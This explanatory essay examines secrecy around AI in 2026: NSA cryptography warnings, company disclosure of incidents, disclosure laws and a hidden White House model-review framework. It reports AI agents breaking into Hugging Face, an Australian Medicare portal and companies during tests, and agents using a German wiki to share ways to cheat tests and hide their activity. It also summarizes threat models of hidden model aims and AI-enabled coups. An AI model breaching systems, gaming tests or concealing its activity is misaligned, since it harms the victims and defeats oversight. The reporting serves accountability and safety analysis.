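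Both statements can be true. The joint one rules out a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It does not rule out a flaw that attackers could use now against a few systems, or one that affects nearly everything but that nobody can use for years. A bank's security officer would handle those two situations very differently, but could not tell from either statement which is closer to the truth.

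Readers could not be sure which discoveries the NSA meant. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the agency referred to several companies and left the lattice standards unchanged in its guidance. Unofficial press accounts trace the warning to unpublished work. An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that it concerned a different discovery from those Anthropic had published, but would not name the companies involved (reported in Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). The Financial Times attributed the warning to work by OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of its sources said that RSA-2048, the widely used 2,048-bit version of RSA, was still secure.

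People tried to infer the secret from what the agency had released. The NSA told operators to remove several methods not approved for these networks, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. It did not say that anyone had broken the older methods. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, proposed that a laboratory might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers or solve a related problem, or that the agency was worried about lattices after all (The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026)). If the first explanation were right, it would be a mistake to wait for quantum computers to arrive before replacing the older methods.

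Some outsiders knew more. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publicly backed the guidance that night. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He said he could not give all the details yet. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that just before Anthropic's papers came out, two members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, had asked a committee chairman to arrange a classified briefing with the companies and several agencies.

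### The reported request to stop

On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report by the next day.

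Even the terms of the request are uncertain. *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Sabah that credits the Financial Times and other outlets, describes a request to pause the research *or* limit it to small teams, so a company could comply without stopping its research. It isn't clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic agreed. If the New York Times has the timing right, Anthropic published its lattice papers after receiving the request. The request may not have covered those papers, or the agency may have seen the drafts and not objected.

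OpenAI may have had its own reasons to stop. According to The Information, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November not to use the company's models on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". This report also comes through Faisal, and it does not establish whether Chen was responding to the NSA.

If the request happened, it resembles the 1981 arrangement in relying on cooperation. Mark and Scher had found no law that lets any agency classify private AI research, so asking may have been the strongest tool the NSA had. But in 1981 a committee of academics negotiated the terms, anyone could read them, and Davida published his objections alongside them. An academic who ignored the reviewers also had much less to lose than a company that wants government contracts and goodwill. The reported 2026 request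 also went further, because the 1981 reviewers looked at finished papers and did not ask anyone to stop their research.

### Time for repairs, and who gets to use the flaw

The argument for secrecy is much stronger here than it was for Szilard's petition or the Green Run. If a company published a practical attack on a cipher in wide use, criminals could adopt it within days, while replacing the cipher could take years. A June 2026 White House memorandum gives agencies until the end of 2030 to protect their most important systems with new methods for agreeing on keys, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. Some devices have their cryptography built into the hardware, so their owners will have to buy new ones. The new methods also need more data. Setting up a key takes 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM, compared with 64 for a common older scheme, according to Patton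 and Schwabe.

A working attack would also expose old messages. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which intelligence agencies store encrypted data that they hope to read one day. No repair can protect a message that somebody has already copied, so each month of delay in releasing an attack gives those secrets another month to go out of date. An attack of this kind may be little more than an idea and some code, which a spy can steal far more easily than the equipment for making plutonium. If a company lets hundreds of researchers look for such attacks, any of them might leak one.

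But the NSA is one of the agencies that would most like to read stored messages. If the companies report a new attack only to the NSA, it can use the attack against foreign governments and anyone else who uses the same cipher until the repairs are finished. It would then have a reason to slow the repairs, or at least not to hurry them, and nobody outside the agency could tell whether it was doing so. The NSA also takes part in the government's testing of AI models, which may give it another way to learn early what the models can break.

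The NSA's record supports both sides. For more than five years, according to the Washington Post, it used a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows instead of reporting the flaw. It warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen the tool, and in May 2017 criminals used the leaked tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. But in January 2020 the agency told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital signatures, and publicly took credit for doing so. Its December 2026 warning also counts in its favor, since an agency that only wanted to exploit the new discoveries would have been better off saying nothing.

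The NSA directs operators of the US government's most sensitive networks to use the lattice standards, which is some evidence that it thinks they are sound. The same instruction would have been weak evidence for Dual_EC, because only the holder of *d* could use the back door, so the agency could have safely used the generator itself. The lattice standards are harder to tamper with because academics from several countries designed them in an open competition, and others spent years attacking them in public.

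A pause on research would weaken this protection, because people trust a cipher when many capable attackers have tried to break it and failed. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, argued in November that AI companies should give academic cryptographers access to their best models and publish the attacks that fail. Otherwise, he thought, people might abandon good ciphers. Peikert is also chief scientific officer at Algorand, a cryptocurrency project, so he has a stake in which ciphers people trust. Another member, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, said that using AI to look for weaknesses "is a must", since it is better to find them before an adversary does. A pause at two American companies would not stop a Chinese laboratory, or a criminal with a good enough open model, from looking for weaknesses.

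The reported request combines measures that need separate justification. Delaying publication of a working attack until people can repair their systems is ordinary practice, and Anthropic did this for HAWK's designers. Stopping the search for attacks is much harder to justify, unless the companies can't prevent theft of what they find. The NSA's close involvement may be useful, because the agency probably knows more about breaking ciphers than anyone else, but this does not explain why it should be the only outsider to see the results. Anthropic had already shown its lattice drafts to independent cryptographers. They could also examine an unpublished attack and press for a deadline for making it public, though each additional person who knows the attack gives foreign intelligence services another target.

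## What AI companies keep to themselves

The companies behind the undisclosed cryptographic findings of 2026 could largely choose whom to tell, because no agency had classified the work. AI companies regularly make similar choices about how much to publish on how they build models, what former employees may say, and when to admit that a model has broken into someone else's computers. In 2026 the public learned of several such break-ins from a victim, a prime minister or a newspaper before hearing from the company responsible.

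### From open research to closed methods

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish. In January 2016 one of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote privately to another, Elon Musk, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that in the meantime sharing everything was useful for recruitment. OpenAI released the email in 2024, after Musk sued the company.

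In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce spam and fake news. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. It released larger versions in stages, and in August two graduate students announced a copy about the same size as the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company had been open about what it was withholding and why, and its paper described the model well enough for others to dispute the danger.

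OpenAI withheld much more about GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training methods, and the computing power used, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was then the more important reason, though he expected that to change. An outsider can't easily tell which reason led to the secrecy, since both justify hiding the same facts. The secrecy also affected people with no interest in building a rival model, such as authors who wanted to know whether OpenAI had copied their books. Most leading American companies now publish about as little on their methods, while some developers, including DeepSeek in China, still release model weights and detailed papers.

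### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the share in the company's value that they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth far more than the rest of his family's savings.

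These terms covered opinions and public facts, which a trade secret agreement does not. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they feared losing money. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI power over former employees' equity, although he may not have read them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from their promises.

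In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them involved no crime. They asked companies to stop punishing employees for criticism about risk, to let them voice it openly, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after this process had failed.

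OpenAI now has a written process for complaints, but it has not clearly granted the last request. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. That wording covers someone who leaks model weights, whom a company has good reason to punish, but it also covers an employee who tells a reporter that managers ignored a danger.

### Four break-ins, by date of disclosure

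In the summer of 2026, several companies found that their models had entered real organizations' computer systems during training or tests. The table compares four cases.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, after warning signs in May and June | Hugging Face on July 16, without knowing the culprit; OpenAI on July 21 |
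| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | The prime minister, September 24 |
| Anthropic's test breaches | April–May | By late July | Anthropic, July 30 |
| Google's Gemini test | May | Late July | The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed it on September 18 |

Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, announced the first attack and reported it to the police. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For most of that time, OpenAI seems not to have known. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask about the attack's effects. It realized that its own agents were responsible only on July 20, when it asked for help cancelling some stolen credentials and heard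 that Hugging Face had already done so. It told the public the next day.

OpenAI was slower to explain how this had happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, dodged reporters' questions on July 23, and that the company promised a technical report without giving a date. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that by July 29 the victim had published a detailed account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points. OpenAI published the full report on August 26, alongside reports by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

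Five weeks is a short time to reconstruct what a large group of agents did, and outside investigators made the result more credible. But one of the most important findings needed little reconstruction, because at least some employees had known it for weeks before the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment, and that an alert in June did not stop the test.

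### Who was waiting, and for what

A company that discovers a breach has to decide when to tell the system's owner and when to tell the public. As with flaws in ciphers, the risk of helping criminals can justify delaying a public announcement, but it seldom justifies a delay in telling the owner. In Australia, OpenAI delayed telling both the owner and the public.

OpenAI's model got into non-public parts of the Australian site, which published statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) says OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing old tests, along with activity on three other government sites. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

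OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed a government agency's address for tips from the public, and staff did not notice the message until the following afternoon. OpenAI later said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The dates come from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages, summarized in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

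That would be a fair reason not to issue a press release, but not for failing to telephone the agency, which had its own logs and could have helped establish the facts. The portal stayed in use until officials took it offline on September 15, more than a month after OpenAI learned of the weakness. Even after that delay, OpenAI's account was unreliable. The email said OpenAI had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

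The Australian government then kept the breach quiet for two weeks. Some of the delay was for repair and investigation, and ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on September 22, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). But officials were also managing publicity. Their messages show they worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, and one planned to ask the company to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

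Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he said the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that by then OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. So the company could investigate and notify at the same time.

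Google stayed silent for a different reason. Its model broke into three companies during tests run by Irregular, a security firm, which told the developers about the problem in late July. Google informed the companies and the authorities, so it was not leaving the victims exposed, but it said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal found out. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that the model had stopped itself before doing further damage, so the safety checks had worked and no announcement was needed.

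This is a weak reason, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered the systems. Google was also withholding evidence that might have helped its reputation. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's model did not stop when it realized it was inside real companies, and researchers would have learned something by comparing the two. Anthropic had announced its first three cases promptly after Irregular told it about them, and it disclosed a fourth in September.

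OpenAI and Meta had breaches in the same tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the public had heard about a series of separate breakouts, although a badly configured test environment was the common cause. One supplier's mistake is weaker evidence of what AI can do than four companies losing control of four models would be, and stronger evidence of how companies choose and supervise suppliers. Each company described only its own part, so readers could get the wrong impression without any company having to lie.

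### The German wiki

In another case, which fell between these, OpenAI decided there was nothing to report. Starting in May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, and turned it into a message board where they shared ways to cheat on tests and hide what they were doing. Two outside researchers found the messages in late August, and Reuters published the story on September 4. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries the Reuters report, cites people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said that some people in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged any investigation.

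OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already described, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. This explanation is partly reasonable, since nobody seems to have lost money or private data, and a company that constantly trains agents will see a lot of odd behavior. But the agents had coordinated on the public internet against the wishes of the people in charge, just before a similar group attacked Hugging Face in July. Anyone trying to judge whether that attack was a fluke would have wanted to know about the earlier activity.

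Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said that he and his colleague Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that the company refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). OpenAI did not need to refuse in order to carry out a repair or investigation. The refusal probably benefited OpenAI most, as it was already under heavy criticism, but outsiders cannot know whether this was why it kept quiet.

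On September 16 OpenAI published rules for disclosing misalignment, its term for model behavior that departs from the intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes how they work. Any employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may need to notify an outsider, have no deadline. A breach like the Australian one could therefore have no publication deadline, although Kwon has since promised that victims will hear immediately.

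OpenAI released six reports with the rules, the earliest about an event in October 2025. In one, an unreleased model had instructed an agent in training to ignore the company's orders and conceal its cheating. OpenAI warned that the reports don't show how often such things happen. The warning is fair, since the six cases were selected, but a regulator would most need to know the frequency, and someone could estimate it from records that OpenAI holds.

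### Models that only insiders use

The model that broke into the Medicare portal was experimental, lacked the full safeguards of public products, and was never meant for release. The Australian government learned of the model because of the break-in. AI companies routinely use such models for their own research and coding, a practice called internal deployment. Customers, outside testers and competitors can examine a released model, but almost nobody outside the company can examine one that is used only internally.

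In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025, Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI models for deception, argued that a company may gain more by using its best model to speed up its own research than by selling it. Each model then helps build a better one, and the gap between what the company has and what the public has seen widens. Apollo warned that a model with hidden aims could influence the design of its successors before anyone noticed, or that the company could gather enormous power without the usual warning signs, such as a product launch or a hiring spree. It wanted companies to set rules on who may use internal models and for what, and to share key facts about those models with government.

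In the same month, *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examined an extreme form of the second danger. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and experts to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plan. A leader with exclusive access to very capable AI could replace many of them with copies of a model that obeys. The paper describes three routes: AI workers openly loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties trained into a model that others then rely on, and a small group's exclusive use of abilities such as hacking or military planning. All three become easier when few people know what the models can do. The paper recommends giving several parties access to the strongest capabilities and auditing models for secret loyalties.

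In his essay *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*, also from that April, Kokotajlo expected companies close to building AI as capable as people at nearly all mental work to keep the most important developments from the public and much of the government. He considers this unsafe because only a project's own few specialists could notice a model misbehaving, and they may share blind spots and an employer. Hundreds of outside researchers could look for errors if they had the evidence. He also objects that a handful of executives and officials would make decisions affecting everyone.

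These arguments depend partly on models much more capable than any that a company has shown it has. A coup also requires control of weapons, money or public offices, and the paper's scenarios depend on AI being able to supply that control or win over the people who have it. Companies also need revenue, so keeping a better model off the market for long would be expensive. Apollo's point about research speed answers this objection only if the model saves the company more than customers would pay. And if a company announces a major advance, its rivals may hurry and cut their own safety work, as Bethe feared would happen after a public argument over the hydrogen bomb.

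The last objection applies mainly to technical methods. A company can publish what a model can do, how it behaved in tests and who may use it without explaining how to build it. Rivals would still learn that something is possible, which has some value to them. The 2026 cases modestly support Kokotajlo's worry about safety, because two outsiders searching the web found and published the wiki messages that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose. Employees in these cases also talked to Reuters despite the rule against media leaks, which shows a limit on secrecy that the coup scenarios tend to play down.

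### What the law requires

California has the most developed American law on disclosure by AI companies. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The strictest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a framework of this kind, written to address specific regulatory obligations.

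The act also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The public does not see these summaries.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers certain deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer might argue that the Hugging Face incident fits the last category, but that seems much harder to argue for the Medicare breach and the wiki. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed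 so far would not cover these events.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes broadly similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, but it is voluntary.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that a code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines that start when the company becomes aware of an incident. Companies have two days to report the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Reports go to regulators, not to the public.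 OpenAI did report the wiki incident, which fits none of these categories neatly, but the European Commission would not say when it received the report.

The European rules also have a gap for internal models. The act applies to models placed on the European market, and The Next Web's account of the Hugging Face report suggests that the reporting duty may not cover the model that did most of the work. In that case, a company could have to report promptly to European regulators about a chatbot without having to report on a more capable system that it never sold.

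Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect and whom that person may tell:

- California's AI act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Other employees have to rely on the state's general law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking.
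- New York and Illinois have general laws that cover workers in any industry. Both protect people who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and Illinois extended its law to such dangers in 2025.
- In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect someone who goes to the press, for instance when regulators have failed to act or the danger is imminent, but the person must have reasonable grounds to think that the company is breaking the law.

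In California, an engineer whose job includes dealing with risk is therefore fairly safe telling an official about a lawful but alarming experiment, and much less safe telling a newspaper. The 2024 letter had asked for protection for employees who tell newspapers about such experiments. The law's preference for officials makes sense when the evidence includes a dangerous method, since a reporter may not know which details to leave out. It works less well if the officials are slow or don't understand what they have received, as in Australia, where staff marked OpenAI's email as low impact.

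A company can meet every disclosure requirement and still keep much confidential. In California, it may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the type of redaction and the reason as far as those concerns permit. The state's public records law does not apply to incident reports or to the summaries on internal models. Beginning in 2027, the state will release information about incidents once a year, but only in anonymous, combined form. Australians could read their officials' messages about the Medicare breach because Senator Fatima Payman requested them and a minister tabled them in parliament, but no such request could obtain the messages that OpenAI's staff sent one another between August 12 and September 10.

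## The undisclosed White House framework for testing AI models

Public records laws apply to rules that federal agencies write, though not to an AI company's internal messages. Around August 1, 2026, the Trump administration finished a framework for examining the most capable American AI models before their release. It discussed the framework with a few AI companies but declined to publish it. A nonprofit sued for the text, and on October 30 the government answered that it would release none of it.

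### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the framework on June 2, 2026. An earlier draft asked companies to submit models up to 90 days before release, but industry representatives argued that this would slow their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The signed version allows up to 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense. The NSA's director uses these tests to decide, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. Under it, a company can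 ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

The 30 days come before the date when the company plans to give the model to those partners, so the public could wait longer. The order makes the benchmarking classified but has no provision for keeping the framework secret. It also states that it does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

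The NSA's role makes sense because few organizations know as much about attacking computers, but it creates the same conflict of interest as the agency's early look at the cryptographic discoveries.

In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model. It warned that a voluntary review would leave gaps if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a government standards agency access to new models, and those agreements had not provided for public transparency either.

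### Ninety minutes to comply

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the government had never before used this export control power to restrict access to an AI model. (Protect Democracy is the nonprofit that later sued for the framework, so its filings argue one side of the case.)

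Accounts differ on how long the suspension lasted. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy calls it a nineteen-day shutdown. According to the complaint, the government lifted the controls on June 30, which is 18 days after June 12, or 19 days counting both dates. The suspension was shorter for a group of unnamed trusted partners, whom the government let use Mythos 5 again before everyone else.

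The reason for the suspension is less clear. The Congressional Research Service describes the suspended model as "showing advanced cyber capabilities", which suggests that officials acted on a security concern. But the company and the administration also had other disputes. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* mentions an attempt by Trump to blacklist Anthropic, and *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says the administration had retaliated against AI companies for limiting how the government could use their technology. The complaint does not give a cause. A company could have received the same directive because its model was too dangerous or because it was out of favor, and outsiders had no published standard for telling which.

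Later that month OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its own new models to customers the government had vetted, although the government had issued no public order. The executive order makes submitting a model voluntary, but a company that had just seen a rival lose its most advanced products in an hour and a half had good reason to cooperate.

### What outsiders could not learn

On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework was finished. The official accepted that it was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the White House went through the framework with selected companies. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) summarizes the parts of the framework that people briefed on the meetings described to reporters. Officials from several parts of the administration would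 examine each model in a high-security environment that logged all access, and even the company's own employees would have restricted access to the model during the review.

These leaks, the order and a few public remarks left a good deal unexplained:

| Subject | What outsiders knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security; open models are exempt | What counts as "advanced" or as a threat |
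| Length of review | Up to 30 days | When the 30 days start, and what happens if officials want longer |
| Trusted partners | Roughly 100 organizations had access in early August | Their names, how officials chose them, and whether they include foreign governments |
| Results | OpenAI had submitted its Astra model | What the reviewers found, and which other companies took part |
| Legal basis | The order cites the Constitution and the laws in general | Which statute, if any, supports the review |

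The figure of 100 organizations comes from De Mooy. She also reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, the public lost a source of test results at about the time the government began asking for more access.

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public learned about Astra's review in September because Sam Altman chose to mention it. He called the process "productive", but nobody outside it could verify this.

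### Favoritism, insiders and missing critics

A bank with early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws can repair its systems before criminals get a similar tool, and a security company with early access can sell a better service than its competitors. De Mooy calls the choice of partners an "industrial policy without accountability" and expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups to lose out because they lack the standing to negotiate. There is no public evidence that officials gave access to friends of the administration. But even if they chose every partner on merit, they could not prove it while the criteria stayed secret.

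The same doubt could arise about any decision on a model. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that people may suspect a company won approval through its political standing, or had its model restricted simply because it annoyed officials. A company also gains little from saying its model passed a serious review if nobody else understands that review.

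Companies that have read the rules also have an advantage over those that have not. They can plan training runs, release dates and security budgets around the rules, while a smaller developer has to guess whether its next model will need a month of review. Protect Democracy adds that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would have to value them without knowing the rules that might delay their main products.

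Lawmakers had the same problem. California legislators were voting on AI standards at the end of their session without knowing what the federal government already asked of companies under the framework. In Washington, Congress was debating whether to renew legal protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks, which were due to expire on September 30. The administration said that GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had also called for, depended on these protections, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. The government had not disclosed which companies were taking part in GOLD EAGLE, the terms on which they had joined or the program's legal basis, so members of Congress could not examine the program they were being asked to protect.

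Finally, secrecy keeps outside experts from finding mistakes in the tests. Protect Democracy points out that researchers studying the Hugging Face attack could not know whether the government's review tested models for similar behavior. The researchers might duplicate the government's work, or they and the government might miss the same thing. A framework for testing AI could easily contain a hidden assumption like General Groves's about the cost of Soviet uranium, and the specialists most likely to notice it were not at the August meeting.

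### Publishing the threshold and hiding the test

De Mooy accepts that a government may reasonably examine powerful models before their release. Her proposal for limiting the secrecy comes from export controls. For decades, she writes, the government published the technical thresholds that made a product subject to control, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer. Companies could look up their obligations, while the government kept its methods for assessing the technology classified.

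Export controls on encryption did lasting harm, but Daniel Bernstein could at least read the licensing rules before he challenged them in court. A company that the NSA's director places under the new framework would find a challenge much harder, because it would not know which standard the director had applied.

De Mooy says the government could publish which kinds of capability trigger a review, how strong the evidence must be and how the director decides, while keeping the test questions and technical findings secret. She also wants a time limit on each review, after which the company may release the model unless the government cites a legal power to stop it. A company that objected would receive written reasons and could appeal to another authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

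De Mooy partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that a model's skill at hacking can't be measured as simply as the number of bits in an encryption key. The usual substitute is the amount of computing used to train the model, since a company knows this in advance. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better methods can produce more capable models from the same computing, and further training after the main run can add abilities with little extra computing. De Mooy therefore treats any published number as a first screen and would add tests for dangerous abilities. The hardest part of the decision would still depend on the classified tests, so a company could know roughly when to expect a review but not predict the result.

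### The case for secrecy

The White House has said that some parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security may involve classified information. A column in Semafor defends the secrecy more fully, arguing that the review mostly gives the government an early understanding of what models can do, which could help with both attacking and defending computer systems, and that a government would want to keep this knowledge private anyway. The column also argues that the government has little to hide yet, because the science of testing AI is young, like aviation in the 1920s, and that critics wrongly imagine it is concealing a finished method.

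The argument about cyber knowledge is a good reason to protect the benchmarks, which the executive order already classified separately. If the government published its hardest test problems, companies could train their models to pass them, and hostile states could see which attacks worried American officials. But the argument does not explain why a developer is not allowed to know how long a review can last or how to appeal. For years, the export rules kept this distinction between sensitive technical details and procedure, even for technologies that armies and spies also wanted.

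Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is harder to decide. Publishing it would tell criminals and foreign intelligence services which organizations hold an unreleased model that is good at hacking, and some of those organizations may have weak security. The government could still publish the criteria for choosing partners, the number of partners and their industries, and show the full list to congressional committees.

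If the method is immature, that seems to be a reason to publish it. An early method probably contains more errors than a mature one, so it would benefit more from the kind of outside criticism that new ciphers receive. The administration may have feared that publishing a rough first version would commit it to bad rules, but it could have labeled the document a draft and revised it. Publication would also have done little harm if there really was little to hide.

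A more practical defense is that companies will share more in a voluntary review if they trust the government to keep the information confidential. The order promises to protect their intellectual property, and a developer might withhold an embarrassing result if it expected the result to become public. This supports keeping companies' submissions confidential. But the framework describes what the government asks for, so it could be published without revealing anything about a particular model.

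### 132 pages, then none

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for the framework, its legal authority, and the names of the companies taking part. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to order disclosure by the end of the month. Another nonprofit, the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House urging it to release the framework.

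The government soon produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), by Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, describes them as almost entirely redacted. They revealed very little except that Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

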